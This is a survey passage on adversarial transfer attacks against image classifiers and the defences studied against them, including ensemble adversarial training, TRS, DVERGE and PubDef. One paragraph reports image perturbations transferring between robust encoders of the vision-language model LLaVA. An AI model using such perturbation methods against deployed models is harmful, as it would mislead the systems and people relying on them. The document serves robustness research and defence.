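Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested purification, a defence that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. They placed eight purifiers, from simple blurring to diffusion models, in front of the same standard ResNet-50. PGD examples computed on the bare classifier succeeded against these defences between 5.0% and 32.8% of the time at 4/255. Examples computed through both a small diffusion purifier and the classifier succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. These rates are far higher than those between robust classifiers, but here the attacker had the exact classifier that every target used. Access to the classifier did not guarantee success, since an attack computed through a blurring filter misled the same classifier behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time.

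The pattern among robust classifiers also appears in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing only its image encoder. They used the standard CLIP encoder and three adversarially trained ones, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. At 4/255, examples computed with the standard encoder caused wrong answers with the robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples computed with one robust encoder succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while white-box attacks on the robust encoders succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time. The normalised rates run from 0.43 to 0.91, well above those for the robust classifiers. The encoders share a design and feed the same language model, which probably makes transfer easier, but this was also true of the standard encoder, whose examples rarely fooled the robust ones. At 16/255, transfer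 between robust encoders succeeded 23.8% to 34.8% of the time, and some transferred attacks did as well as white-box ones.

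## Whether adversarially trained models converge on the same classifier

If every robust model relied on the same patterns, an attacker with one robust surrogate could threaten every robust target. Awad and colleagues, who think that robust models rely on similar features, warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers many powerful surrogates. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust, and concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

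The claim adapts the universality hypothesis, a conjecture that networks trained on the same task learn the same features whatever their architecture or starting weights. Jones and colleagues propose that this holds once training imposes a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. In the Gaussian example, robust training makes all models the same because only one feature survives the attack. But real images contain many robust features, so two robust networks could still rely on different ones.

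### CKA and inverted images

Researchers cannot compare two networks' representations (their outputs just before the final layer) neuron by neuron, because the neurons come in an arbitrary order and may differ in number. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how the representations vary across many images. The researcher passes the same $N$ images through both networks, stores the outputs in matrices $R$ and $R'$ with one row per image, subtracts each column's mean, and computes

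$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation does not change it.

If each network has a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. In an online article, *a better index of similarity*, Jones shows how CKA can mislead, using one neuron that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Suppose ears are visible in 50 of 100 photographs, tails in 50, and both in 45. The correlation is then 0.8 and CKA is 0.64, although the neurons respond to different parts of the picture.

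Image inversion separates features that usually occur together. It takes a seed image $s$ and a target image $t$ from a different class, and changes the seed by gradient descent until the network represents it like the target:

$$\min_s \frac{\|\phi(s) - \phi(t)\|_2}{\|\phi(t)\|_2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's representation. The search changes only features that affect $\phi$, so the rest of the seed stays the same. If the seed is a toucan and the target is a cat, a search using the tail-detecting network would produce a toucan with a cat's tail, and the other network's ear detector would not respond to it.

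Nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average representational similarity (CKA) of 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower scores on inverted ones. Their apparent similarity came largely from features that occur together in photographs. The scores on inverted images rose as the networks became more robust, which is the main evidence for the claim of universality.

Inversion is closely related to a transfer attack. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show that inverted images from standard networks look almost identical to the seed, while those from robust networks contain visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. An image that looks like a toucan but has a cat's representation is in effect a targeted adversarial example with no fixed limit on the perturbation. Springer and colleagues used nearly the same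 procedure to attack representations. Similarity on inverted images is therefore partly a measure of transfer, so it is not fully independent evidence of what causes transfer.

### How much PGD-trained networks share

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed a very similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They start the search from random pixels and use CKA to measure how similarly a second network represents the inverted images and the originals. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained networks had an ℓ2 budget of 1. Where both networks had the same kind of training, the table gives two figures, one for each direction of the test.

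| Network that made the inverted images | Network tested on them | CKA on ordinary images | Score on inverted images | Same answer on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 52%, 35% |
| PGD-trained | PGD-trained | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 89%, 90% |
| PGD-trained | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | PGD-trained | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

On ordinary images, the two standard networks are slightly more similar by CKA than the two PGD-trained ones. On inverted images, the PGD-trained pair is much more similar. Inverted images also show that a standard network responds to much of what a robust network uses, while a robust network responds to little of what a standard network uses. Jones and colleagues report the same asymmetry, and it also appears in transfer attacks between standard and robust models.

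Nanda and colleagues also compared a network trained with one gradient step to one trained with ten. The single-step network kept 34.6% accuracy under attack and the ten-step network kept 51.5%. The scores between them were 0.86 and 0.93. Single-step training can therefore lead to much the same features as PGD training when it produces real robustness. The comparison does not cover networks that have collapsed into gradient masking.

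The training method matters more than these figures suggest. TRADES and MART, variants of adversarial training with different loss functions, produced ResNet-18s about as accurate and robust as plain PGD training did, but most pairings between the methods scored only around 0.5. Even two plain PGD-trained networks scored below 0.1 when the researchers searched for inverted images that the second network would represent as differently as possible. Such images show that the networks are not identical, but an ordinary transfer attacker has no reason to look for them.

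### The test on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on CKA or on ImageNet. They used up to seven convolutional designs on ImageNet, ImageNet100 (a subset with 100 classes) and CIFAR-10. They compared standard networks with one another, and PGD-trained networks with others trained at the same ℓ2 budget, from 0.25 to 3 on the two ImageNet sets and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. Besides CKA, they used three other measures:

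- **Procrustes distance** rotates one network's representations to match the other's as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance, $\min_Q \|RQ - R'\|_F$.
- **Jaccard similarity** finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both representations and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If six of the ten coincide, the score is 6/14, or 0.43.
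- **Representation topology divergence** compares features of the overall shape, such as how the points cluster.

On ImageNet, representations of ordinary images grew more alike by all four measures as robustness increased. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. Representations on ImageNet100 were very similar regardless of robustness, but those on CIFAR-10 were not. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. The trend Jones and colleagues found is therefore not an artefact of CKA, and it is much more consistent for the features a network uses than for its representations of ordinary images.

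The weak result on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect uneven training. Klabunde and colleagues trained these networks with almost the same settings as the ImageNet networks, and at a budget of 1 their clean accuracy ranged from 57.5% for a ResNeXt-50 to 86.1% for a ResNet-18. Networks that differ this much in accuracy would probably have different representations even if well-trained networks tended to have similar ones.

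### Why robust networks give different answers

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions, which the earlier work had not focused on. As robustness rose, pairs of networks agreed on a smaller share of ordinary images but a larger share of inverted ones. Comparing the full predicted probabilities instead of only the chosen class led to the same conclusion.

Part of the fall on ordinary images comes from lower accuracy. If two networks have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, their agreement $A$ must satisfy

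$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |a_1 - a_2|$$

The upper limit holds because the networks disagree whenever only one of them is right. The standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had ImageNet accuracies of 69.8% and 75.8%, so their agreement had to lie between 45.6% and 94.0%. At a training budget of 3, the accuracies were 53.1% and 62.8%, and the limits on agreement were 15.9% and 90.3%. The range is wider for the robust networks because they make more mistakes, and two networks that are both wrong can predict any of many different classes.

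Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the range between these limits, so the fall in raw agreement is weak evidence that robustness makes networks more different. It is much stronger evidence that robustness does not make them the same, because the upper limit hardly moved and the robust networks stayed well below it.

On ImageNet at a budget of 3, three of the four measures showed that the models' representations were more similar for images on which their predictions differed than for images on which they agreed. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, was slightly lower for the disputed images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. These results pointed to the final layer, which turns the representation into a class, as the source of the disagreement.

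Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the final layer of each robust network with a new one and trained only that layer for 30 epochs. The retrained networks agreed with one another more often than the original robust networks or standard networks did, apart from pairs involving the weaker ResNet-18. Agreement rose even though retraining lowered clean accuracy, which usually reduces agreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that networks settle from the first layer upwards, so the final layers receive similar inputs only late in training and have too little time to converge.

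Retraining also made the networks somewhat less robust, since the new layers learned from clean images. The experiment did not give standard networks new final layers in the same way, so part of the extra agreement may come from the shared retraining procedure. The experiment does show that networks with similar robust representations can still classify images differently because their final layers use those representations differently.

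### Same answers, same features, same weak directions

The statement that two models "share classification boundaries" can mean at least three things:

- **Same answers:** the models assign the same class to most clean inputs.
- **Same features:** the models respond to the same patterns in the input.
- **Same weak directions:** a small change that pushes one model towards a mistake pushes the other towards one too.

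Two models can give different answers on many inputs and have exactly the same weak directions. Suppose that models A and B both compute the score $s = w^\top x$, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+1$ in the positive class and $-1$ in the negative class. Model A answers "positive" when $s$ is above 0.5, and model B when it is above $-0.5$. Each is right 81.2% of the time. They disagree whenever $s$ falls between the two thresholds, which happens with probability

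$$\Phi(-0.5) - \Phi(-1.5) \approx 0.242$$

The models differ only in an offset, which in a neural network would belong to the final layer. They disagree on almost a quarter of inputs, but an attack that uses its full perturbation budget makes the same change whichever model it is computed on. The transferred attack is therefore identical to the white-box attack, and the normalised transfer rate is exactly 1.

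Two models can also have a CKA of 1 on clean inputs without sharing weaknesses. Suppose each clean input consists of two numbers, both equal to the label, and model C reads only the first number while model D reads only the second. They agree on every clean input, and their CKA there is 1, but an attack on C changes only the first number and never affects D. Inversion detects the difference because it turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(1, -1)$ to make C answer $+1$, while D still answers $-1$. Tramèr and colleagues built a less extreme case with their altered digits, on which a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate but had separate weaknesses.

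Weak directions can coincide even when the representations look different. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this by rewriting a network $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$ with any invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)^\top\, Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$$

CKA ignores rotations but not uneven stretching, so it can be low between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated neurons that vary equally. Multiplying one of them by 100 and dividing its weight in the final layer by 100 lowers the CKA between the two versions to about 0.10. The output is still the same for every input, so every perturbation of the input has the same effect on both versions.

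Shared features can produce shared weak directions if the networks also compute and combine them in the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlap. If $W_e$ maps the input to the representation, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the final-layer weights for two classes, the best ℓ2 perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ points along $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. Rotating the representation and the class weights together leaves this direction unchanged, because $Q^\top Q = I$ for a rotation $Q$:

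$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$$

Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the training data constrained the arrangement of features. When the data did not constrain it, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. Partial constraints raised the rate to 33%, and data that forced nearly the same arrangement on every network raised it to 98%. They used standard networks and left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement to future work.

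### Which kind of sharing transfer needs

A transfer attack works only if it moves the input in a direction that raises the loss of both the source model and the target. Shared features are one reason two models may have such directions in common. Agreement on clean inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to transfer.

PGD-trained models do not all give the same answers. On ImageNet, the accuracies of the robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ by 9.7 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 9.7% of images. There is better evidence that PGD-trained models share features, especially from inverted images, but the scores for TRADES and MART show that robust networks need not all use the same ones.

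Wang, Zheng and colleagues use sensitivity maps and normalised transfer rates to show that PGD-trained models are vulnerable in some of the same directions, even across architectures. The targeted attacks of Springer and colleagues also support this, because a targeted attack that transfers suggests that both networks use similar information in the same way. The overlap is only partial, since white-box attacks usually do much better than transfer attacks at small perturbation budgets.

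Parts of robust models' boundaries have the same orientation, but the models do not literally share boundaries, since identical boundaries would give identical answers. The gap between their boundaries matters when the attacker's budget is small. In the example of models A and B, the smallest change that makes A misclassify a positive input leaves the score one unit short of B's threshold. A larger budget can let the attacker cross both thresholds, even though the models agree no more often on clean inputs. Frequent disagreement on ordinary images is therefore not evidence that a defended model will resist transfer attacks.

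## Defences that train a model to fail differently from its surrogates

PGD training makes adversarial examples rarer, but robust models still share some of the remaining ones. Several other defences aim to reduce this sharing by training a model so that perturbations computed on other models have little effect on it, even if a white-box attack would still succeed.

### Examples from fixed outside models

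The oldest of these defences, ensemble adversarial training, was a response to gradient masking. An FGSM-trained model can lower its loss by bending its own gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues took most of their adversarial examples from other networks whose parameters stayed fixed. If $\delta_i(x)$ is the perturbation computed on outside network $i$, the loss on these examples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\; x + \delta_i(x),\; y)\big]$$

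The parameters $\theta$ now appear only once in the loss. Training cannot weaken $\delta_i(x)$, so the model can lower the loss only by classifying the perturbed image correctly.

Half the images in each training batch were Step-LL examples. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues generated these examples from a randomly chosen source, either the model being trained or one of two or three outside networks. For the test, they ran five attacks on each of three networks not used in training, and on the three combined. The table gives error rates at a maximum perturbation of 16/256, and its last column gives the rate for the worst of these 20 attacks.

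| Network and training | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two outside networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three outside networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
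| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two outside networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transfer attack raised the error of the Step-LL-trained Inception ResNet v2 by 14.7 points and that of the ensemble-trained one by 6.8 points. Adding a third outside network to Inception v3's training barely improved its resistance to transfer attacks, and it raised the white-box error by 13 points because the model was trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from generating adversarial examples on networks other than the one being trained, and much less from the variety of those examples.

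The method also reduced gradient masking. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, one Step-LL step reached 13% and 18% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, up from 7% after Step-LL training alone. But the models gained no general white-box robustness, since multi-step attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors as on the Step-LL-trained network.

### Later attacks on ensemble adversarial training

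Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error that a future transfer attack can cause, provided the attack is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. The condition seemed to hold for a while. Their Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on the other teams' attacks and 97.9% on the clean images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy to classify.

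They then released the model, and most of the leading final entries built on it. The eventual winner, which used a different method to remove noise from images, also averaged 95.3% across many attacks, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%, so a high average does not rule out an attack that nearly always works. The best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released model.

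By 2020 the condition clearly no longer held. An attack by Wu and colleagues, which makes more use of gradients through a residual network's skip connections, reduced the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 to 22% accuracy with perturbations of up to 16/255. In a note added that April, Tramèr and colleagues called multi-step adversarial training the state of the art against both white-box and black-box attacks.

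Newer attacks succeed even more often. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used a standard Inception v3 as the surrogate to attack all three ensemble-trained networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their method, FRO, averages gradients over copies of the image that it has stretched in places and tilted in perspective. The table compares its success rates with those of two 2025 attacks that also average over altered copies.

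| Attack | Inception v3, two outside networks | Inception v3, three outside networks | Inception ResNet v2 | PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS (2025) | 86.5% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| SID (2025) | 91.7% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| FRO (2026) | 96.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 43.0% |

All three defended networks had been trained on adversarial examples from a standard Inception v3. The attackers therefore needed only a better way to compute perturbations on a kind of surrogate already used in that training.

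The PGD-trained model did much better than its column suggests. Even the weakest of the six attacks scored 37.8% against it, so most of its errors were probably on images it misclassifies without any attack. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, plain iterative FGSM scored 39.7% on a PGD-trained model, and GRA, an advanced gradient attack, scored 49.7%. Better attacks have gained perhaps ten percentage points against PGD training, but they have undone nearly all the protection from ensemble adversarial training.

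### Ensembles and orthogonal models

Another approach changes the model's gradients directly. It began with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. If a perturbation causes errors in only one or two members, the rest can outvote them, so researchers tried to give the members different weaknesses.

DVERGE, a 2020 method, trains each network in an ensemble on adversarial examples computed on the others. Training on these examples, which exploit differences between the networks' internal features, discourages the networks from relying on the same non-robust features. Kariyappa and Qureshi had earlier proposed penalizing alignment between ensemble members' gradients.

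Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, applied such a penalty to a single model. They first trained an ordinary reference network with parameters $\theta_r$ and froze it. The defended model then minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\cdot \nabla_x L(\theta_r, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta_r, x, y)\|_2}\right]$$

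The first term of the loss rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes alignment between the model's gradient and the reference network's. With $\gamma$ above 30, the two gradients were nearly at right angles. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 13/255, a VGG-11 trained this way was 36.7% more robust to transferred FGSM examples than an ordinary one, and 67.8% more robust to transferred PGD examples.

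The penalty as printed keeps decreasing as the cosine falls below zero, so a large $\gamma$ could push the gradients towards opposite directions. A perturbation computed on the reference network would then help the target, but an attacker could harm the target by subtracting the perturbation instead of adding it. Squaring the cosine would remove this incentive.

More fundamentally, the penalty covers only one reference network at the clean image, while an attacker may use a different network and move some distance from that image.

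### Why misaligned gradients need smoothness

Two loss surfaces can be almost identical even though their gradients are at right angles. Suppose that an attacker can change two pixels by $t$ and $s$. The surrogate's loss is $0.5 + 4t$, and the target's is

$$L_t = 0.5 + 4t + s - 0.004\,\sin(1000\,t)$$

At the clean image, the surrogate's gradient is $(4, 0)$ and the target's is $(4 - 4,\; 1) = (0, 1)$, so the cosine is zero and the penalty is satisfied. But the ripple never changes the target's loss by more than 0.004, so the penalty has masked the gradient without moving the boundary. When the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient to $t = 0.1$, the target's loss still rises to about 0.90, past the 0.69 at which a two-class model makes a mistake.

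A limit on curvature rules this out. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance moved, and for such a loss

$$L_t(x + \delta) \le L_t(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L_t(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If $\delta$ follows the surrogate's gradient and the two gradients are orthogonal, the middle term is zero. With a clean loss of 0.5 and a step of length 0.1, the target's answer is safe as long as $0.5 + 0.005\beta$ stays below 0.69, so $\beta$ must be below about 38. Doubling the step length divides this limit by four. The rippled loss has a $\beta$ of 4,000.

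*TRS* (2021) turned this idea into upper and lower bounds on transfer. Both bounds depend on how closely the two models' gradients align and how smooth the models are. Together they imply that smooth models with orthogonal gradients rarely share adversarial examples. The proof requires both models to be smooth, because a multi-step attack on a sharply curved surrogate can turn away from its starting gradient. An ensemble's designer can smooth every member, but a defender has no control over the attacker's surrogate.

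Transferability Reduced Smooth training (TRS), which is built on these bounds, penalises the cosine between each pair of members' gradients and the length of the gradients. It outperformed six earlier ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks. Results were less favourable when the attacks came from outside the ensemble. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested several such defences on CIFAR-10 with 264 transfer attacks, pairing 11 algorithms with 24 public networks, half of them robustly trained. The table shows each defence's accuracy under the attack that worked best against it.

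| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3% | 68.8% |

TRS and DVERGE train the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, but not from the attacker's surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to correct this with Frozen TRS, which trains one network with the TRS penalties against a set of fixed public networks, much as Jalwana and colleagues did with one reference network. This raised accuracy under attack to 49.9%, still well below that of plain adversarial training.

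Adding either diversity method to adversarial training slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not improve accuracy under transfer attacks. The exception was TRS on CIFAR-100, which reached 39.1% accuracy under the best attack when combined with adversarial training, compared with 32.8% for the adversarially trained baseline.

### PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, PubDef, returns to training on transferred examples. It assumes an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but who can't train a model or send the target many queries. The attacker then has a finite list of options, each pairing a source model with an attack algorithm, so the contest is a game in which the attacker picks a pair and the defender picks a model.

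In a simple version of the game, the defender trained four CIFAR-10 networks, each on PGD examples from a different public model, and chose among them at random. With both sides playing optimally, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. Each network was a specialist, and the defender often deployed the wrong one. A single network trained on all four sources did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them. Its objective gives each attack $i$ a weight $\pi_i$, with the weights adding up to 1:

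$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta,\, x + \delta_i(x),\, y)\Big]$$

Nobody knows how to compute the equilibrium of this larger game efficiently, so Sitawarin and colleagues used heuristics. They found that picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as more elaborate heuristics.

The objective is close to that of ensemble adversarial training, but PubDef never trains on its own adversarial examples, and it uses PGD instead of a single step. It also chooses its sources differently, taking one from each of four groups of public models: standard, ℓ∞-robust, ℓ2-robust, and robust to corruptions such as blur. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped the models this way because they found that how a model was trained matters more than its architecture. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, PubDef used only three sources because there were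 no suitable ℓ2-robust models. Using all 24 models gained about a point of accuracy under attack and lost about a point on clean images.

Since the source models are fixed, the defender can compute all the perturbations before training begins. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a 50-epoch run takes as much compute as 26 epochs of adversarial training.

The next table compares PubDef with the most robust public model of the same architecture on RobustBench. An undefended network scored zero under the best transfer attack on all three datasets.

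| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is the most trustworthy. On the other two datasets, the source models include a network whose authors, year and architecture match those of the adversarially trained baseline. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded that network when they tested the baseline, the best "transfer" attack on those datasets was a white-box attack. The ImageNet figure is consistent with this. White-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against the PGD-trained ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested, which would reduce a clean accuracy of 63.0% to about 35%.

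On CIFAR-10, about half of PubDef's lead over the adversarially trained network comes from its higher clean accuracy. The best transfer attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by 7.5 points and the other network's by 16.5.

### Surrogates outside the assumed set

PubDef trains a model on PGD examples from three or four source models, and most of the 264 test attacks used a different source model or algorithm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.3% under the attacks seen in training to 88.6% under the strongest attack. On ImageNet, it fell from 70.6% to 63.0%. Attacks computed jointly on one model from each group were no more effective.

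Generalisation was much weaker when a whole group was missing from training. Sitawarin and colleagues left out each group in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Group left out of training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Standard | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| ℓ∞-robust | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| ℓ2-robust | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Corruption-robust | 94.9% | 56.9% |

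When PubDef trained without a source from one group, the best attack always came from that group. Leaving out either the ℓ2-robust or the corruption-robust source dropped PubDef below the 68.8% of adversarial training. When the defender picked four sources without making sure every group was represented, PubDef averaged 62.9%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the permitted region, so a few of them can represent the rest. Perturbations from different ℓ∞-robust models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and those from ℓ2-robust models had 0.24. This agrees with other evidence that robust models are vulnerable in similar directions. However, perturbations from standard models had a similarity of only 0.04, and they acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover this case.

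An attacker could also use a surrogate outside the set by training a private one, perhaps on images labelled by the target. Sitawarin and colleagues name this as a limitation but tested neither it nor the transfer attacks of 2025 and 2026. PubDef's results are stronger than those of ensemble adversarial training in 2017, but that method also held up fairly well against the transfer attacks its designers tried.

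PubDef alone offers little protection against attackers who can see its weights or query it. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, so its boundary must still lie close to the images in directions that attacks computed on public models don't take. With 1,000 queries, the Square attack reduced PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to each incoming image makes query-based attacks much harder. With the stronger noise setting, PubDef kept 79.8% under Square and the adversarially trained network kept 78.9%, though PubDef's clean accuracy fell to 88.9%.

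### Tuning the learning rate

Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tried to make a model resist transfer without using any adversarial examples in training. They varied ordinary training settings, above all the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings and a budget of 8/255, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries. These are the results for single networks:

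| Dataset and learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

Lowering the learning rate made the networks harder to attack from a surrogate but easier to attack directly. Their weaknesses became less like those of the surrogates, but the networks did not become more robust overall. The tradeoff was poor on ImageNet, where transfer robustness rose by nine points and clean accuracy fell by 22.

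Zimmer and Karame explain the result by smoothness. A low learning rate leads to a less smooth loss, and they argue that examples from smooth surrogates transfer poorly to such a target. This seems to contradict TRS, and their own formula does not settle the matter. In the upper bound on transfer that they adapt from TRS, the target contributes the term

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + S)/2}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

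Here $\xi$ is the target's average clean loss, $\ell$ is its smallest loss on any wrong label, $B$ limits the size of its gradient, $S$ is the highest alignment between its gradient and the surrogate's, and $\sigma$ is larger when the loss is less smooth. Raising $\sigma$ shrinks the denominator, so the bound gets worse. A less smooth loss can help the defender only if it also lowers $S$ by enough to compensate. Zimmer and Karame measured lower alignment at low learning rates, which makes misalignment a better explanation of their results than lack of smoothness.

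An attacker could counter this defence by training a surrogate with the same low learning rate as the target, since attacks generally transfer best from a surrogate trained the same way. Zimmer and Karame used default settings for all their surrogates, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain would survive such an attack.

They also searched 100 combinations of settings for one that balanced robustness to transfer and query attacks. The best single network had 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. An ensemble of five networks, each trained on a separate fifth of the data, reached 87%, 62% and 44% on the same measures, and adversarial training reached 86%, 69% and 68%. Tuning takes far less compute, with about 41 epochs of ordinary training compared with up to 40 GPU hours for an adversarially trained model, but the tuned models were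 less robust to both attacks and only one percentage point more accurate on clean images.

### How the methods compare

The figures below are for CIFAR-10, except those for ensemble adversarial training, which are for ImageNet. They come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Clean accuracy lost | White-box robustness | Accuracy under transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
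| Ensemble adversarial training | 0.6 to 2.2 points | Poor beyond single-step attacks | 66% to 73% in 2017, 22% or less by 2020 |
| TRS and DVERGE | 6 to 8 points | Better than earlier ensembles for TRS | 30% to 33% |
| PubDef | 0.2 points | None | 88.6%, or 57% to 83% with a source group missing |
| Tuned single network | 8 points | Not tested | 51% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 9 to 11 points | Up to 75% at 8/255 | 69% |

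Zimmer and Karame used different transfer attacks from Sitawarin and colleagues, but both groups arrived at almost the same figure for adversarial training, 69%. That figure also depends least on guessing the attacker's surrogate, because a transfer attack can't find an adversarial example that training has removed, whichever model the attacker uses. PubDef is a reasonable choice for a defender who needs to preserve clean accuracy, can keep the weights secret and can limit queries. The case for diversity penalties alone is weakest, since they lowered clean accuracy by several points and gave little protection against outside surrogates.

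### What public weights and checkpoints give away

Publishing a model's weights lets attackers use white-box attacks instead of transfer attacks. This would reduce PubDef's accuracy from 88.6% to zero. The drop is smaller for a PGD-trained model. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about 14 points less accurate under white-box attacks than under transfer attacks from a surrogate that was also PGD-trained. Attackers can also use a published model as a surrogate for attacking other people's models.

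Revealing only whether a model is adversarially trained increases its error much less, by at most about one point in the game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed. Attackers who know whether the model is adversarially trained can pick a matching surrogate, but this does not help every attack. Two of the attacks tested, BIA and SSAH, did better against robust ImageNet models when they used a standard surrogate.

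Many defenders fine-tune a public model on private data. The final weights are secret, but an attacker can download the public model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies this situation in speech recognition, where a successful attack raises the word error rate, a measure of transcription mistakes. Attacks computed on the public model raised the average word error rate of privately fine-tuned models to 42.8 after standard adversarial fine-tuning and to 27.8 after the paper's defence.

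Most of that advantage disappeared when the attacker knew the defence procedure. Without access to the private data, the attacker applied the procedure to a public speech dataset and used the resulting model as the surrogate. Error rates under this attack were 45.0 for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 43.1 for the new defence, so its lead shrank from 15 points to about 2. PubDef may be vulnerable to the same attack, since its source models and training method are public. An attacker able to train a network could build their own PubDef model and use it as the surrogate.

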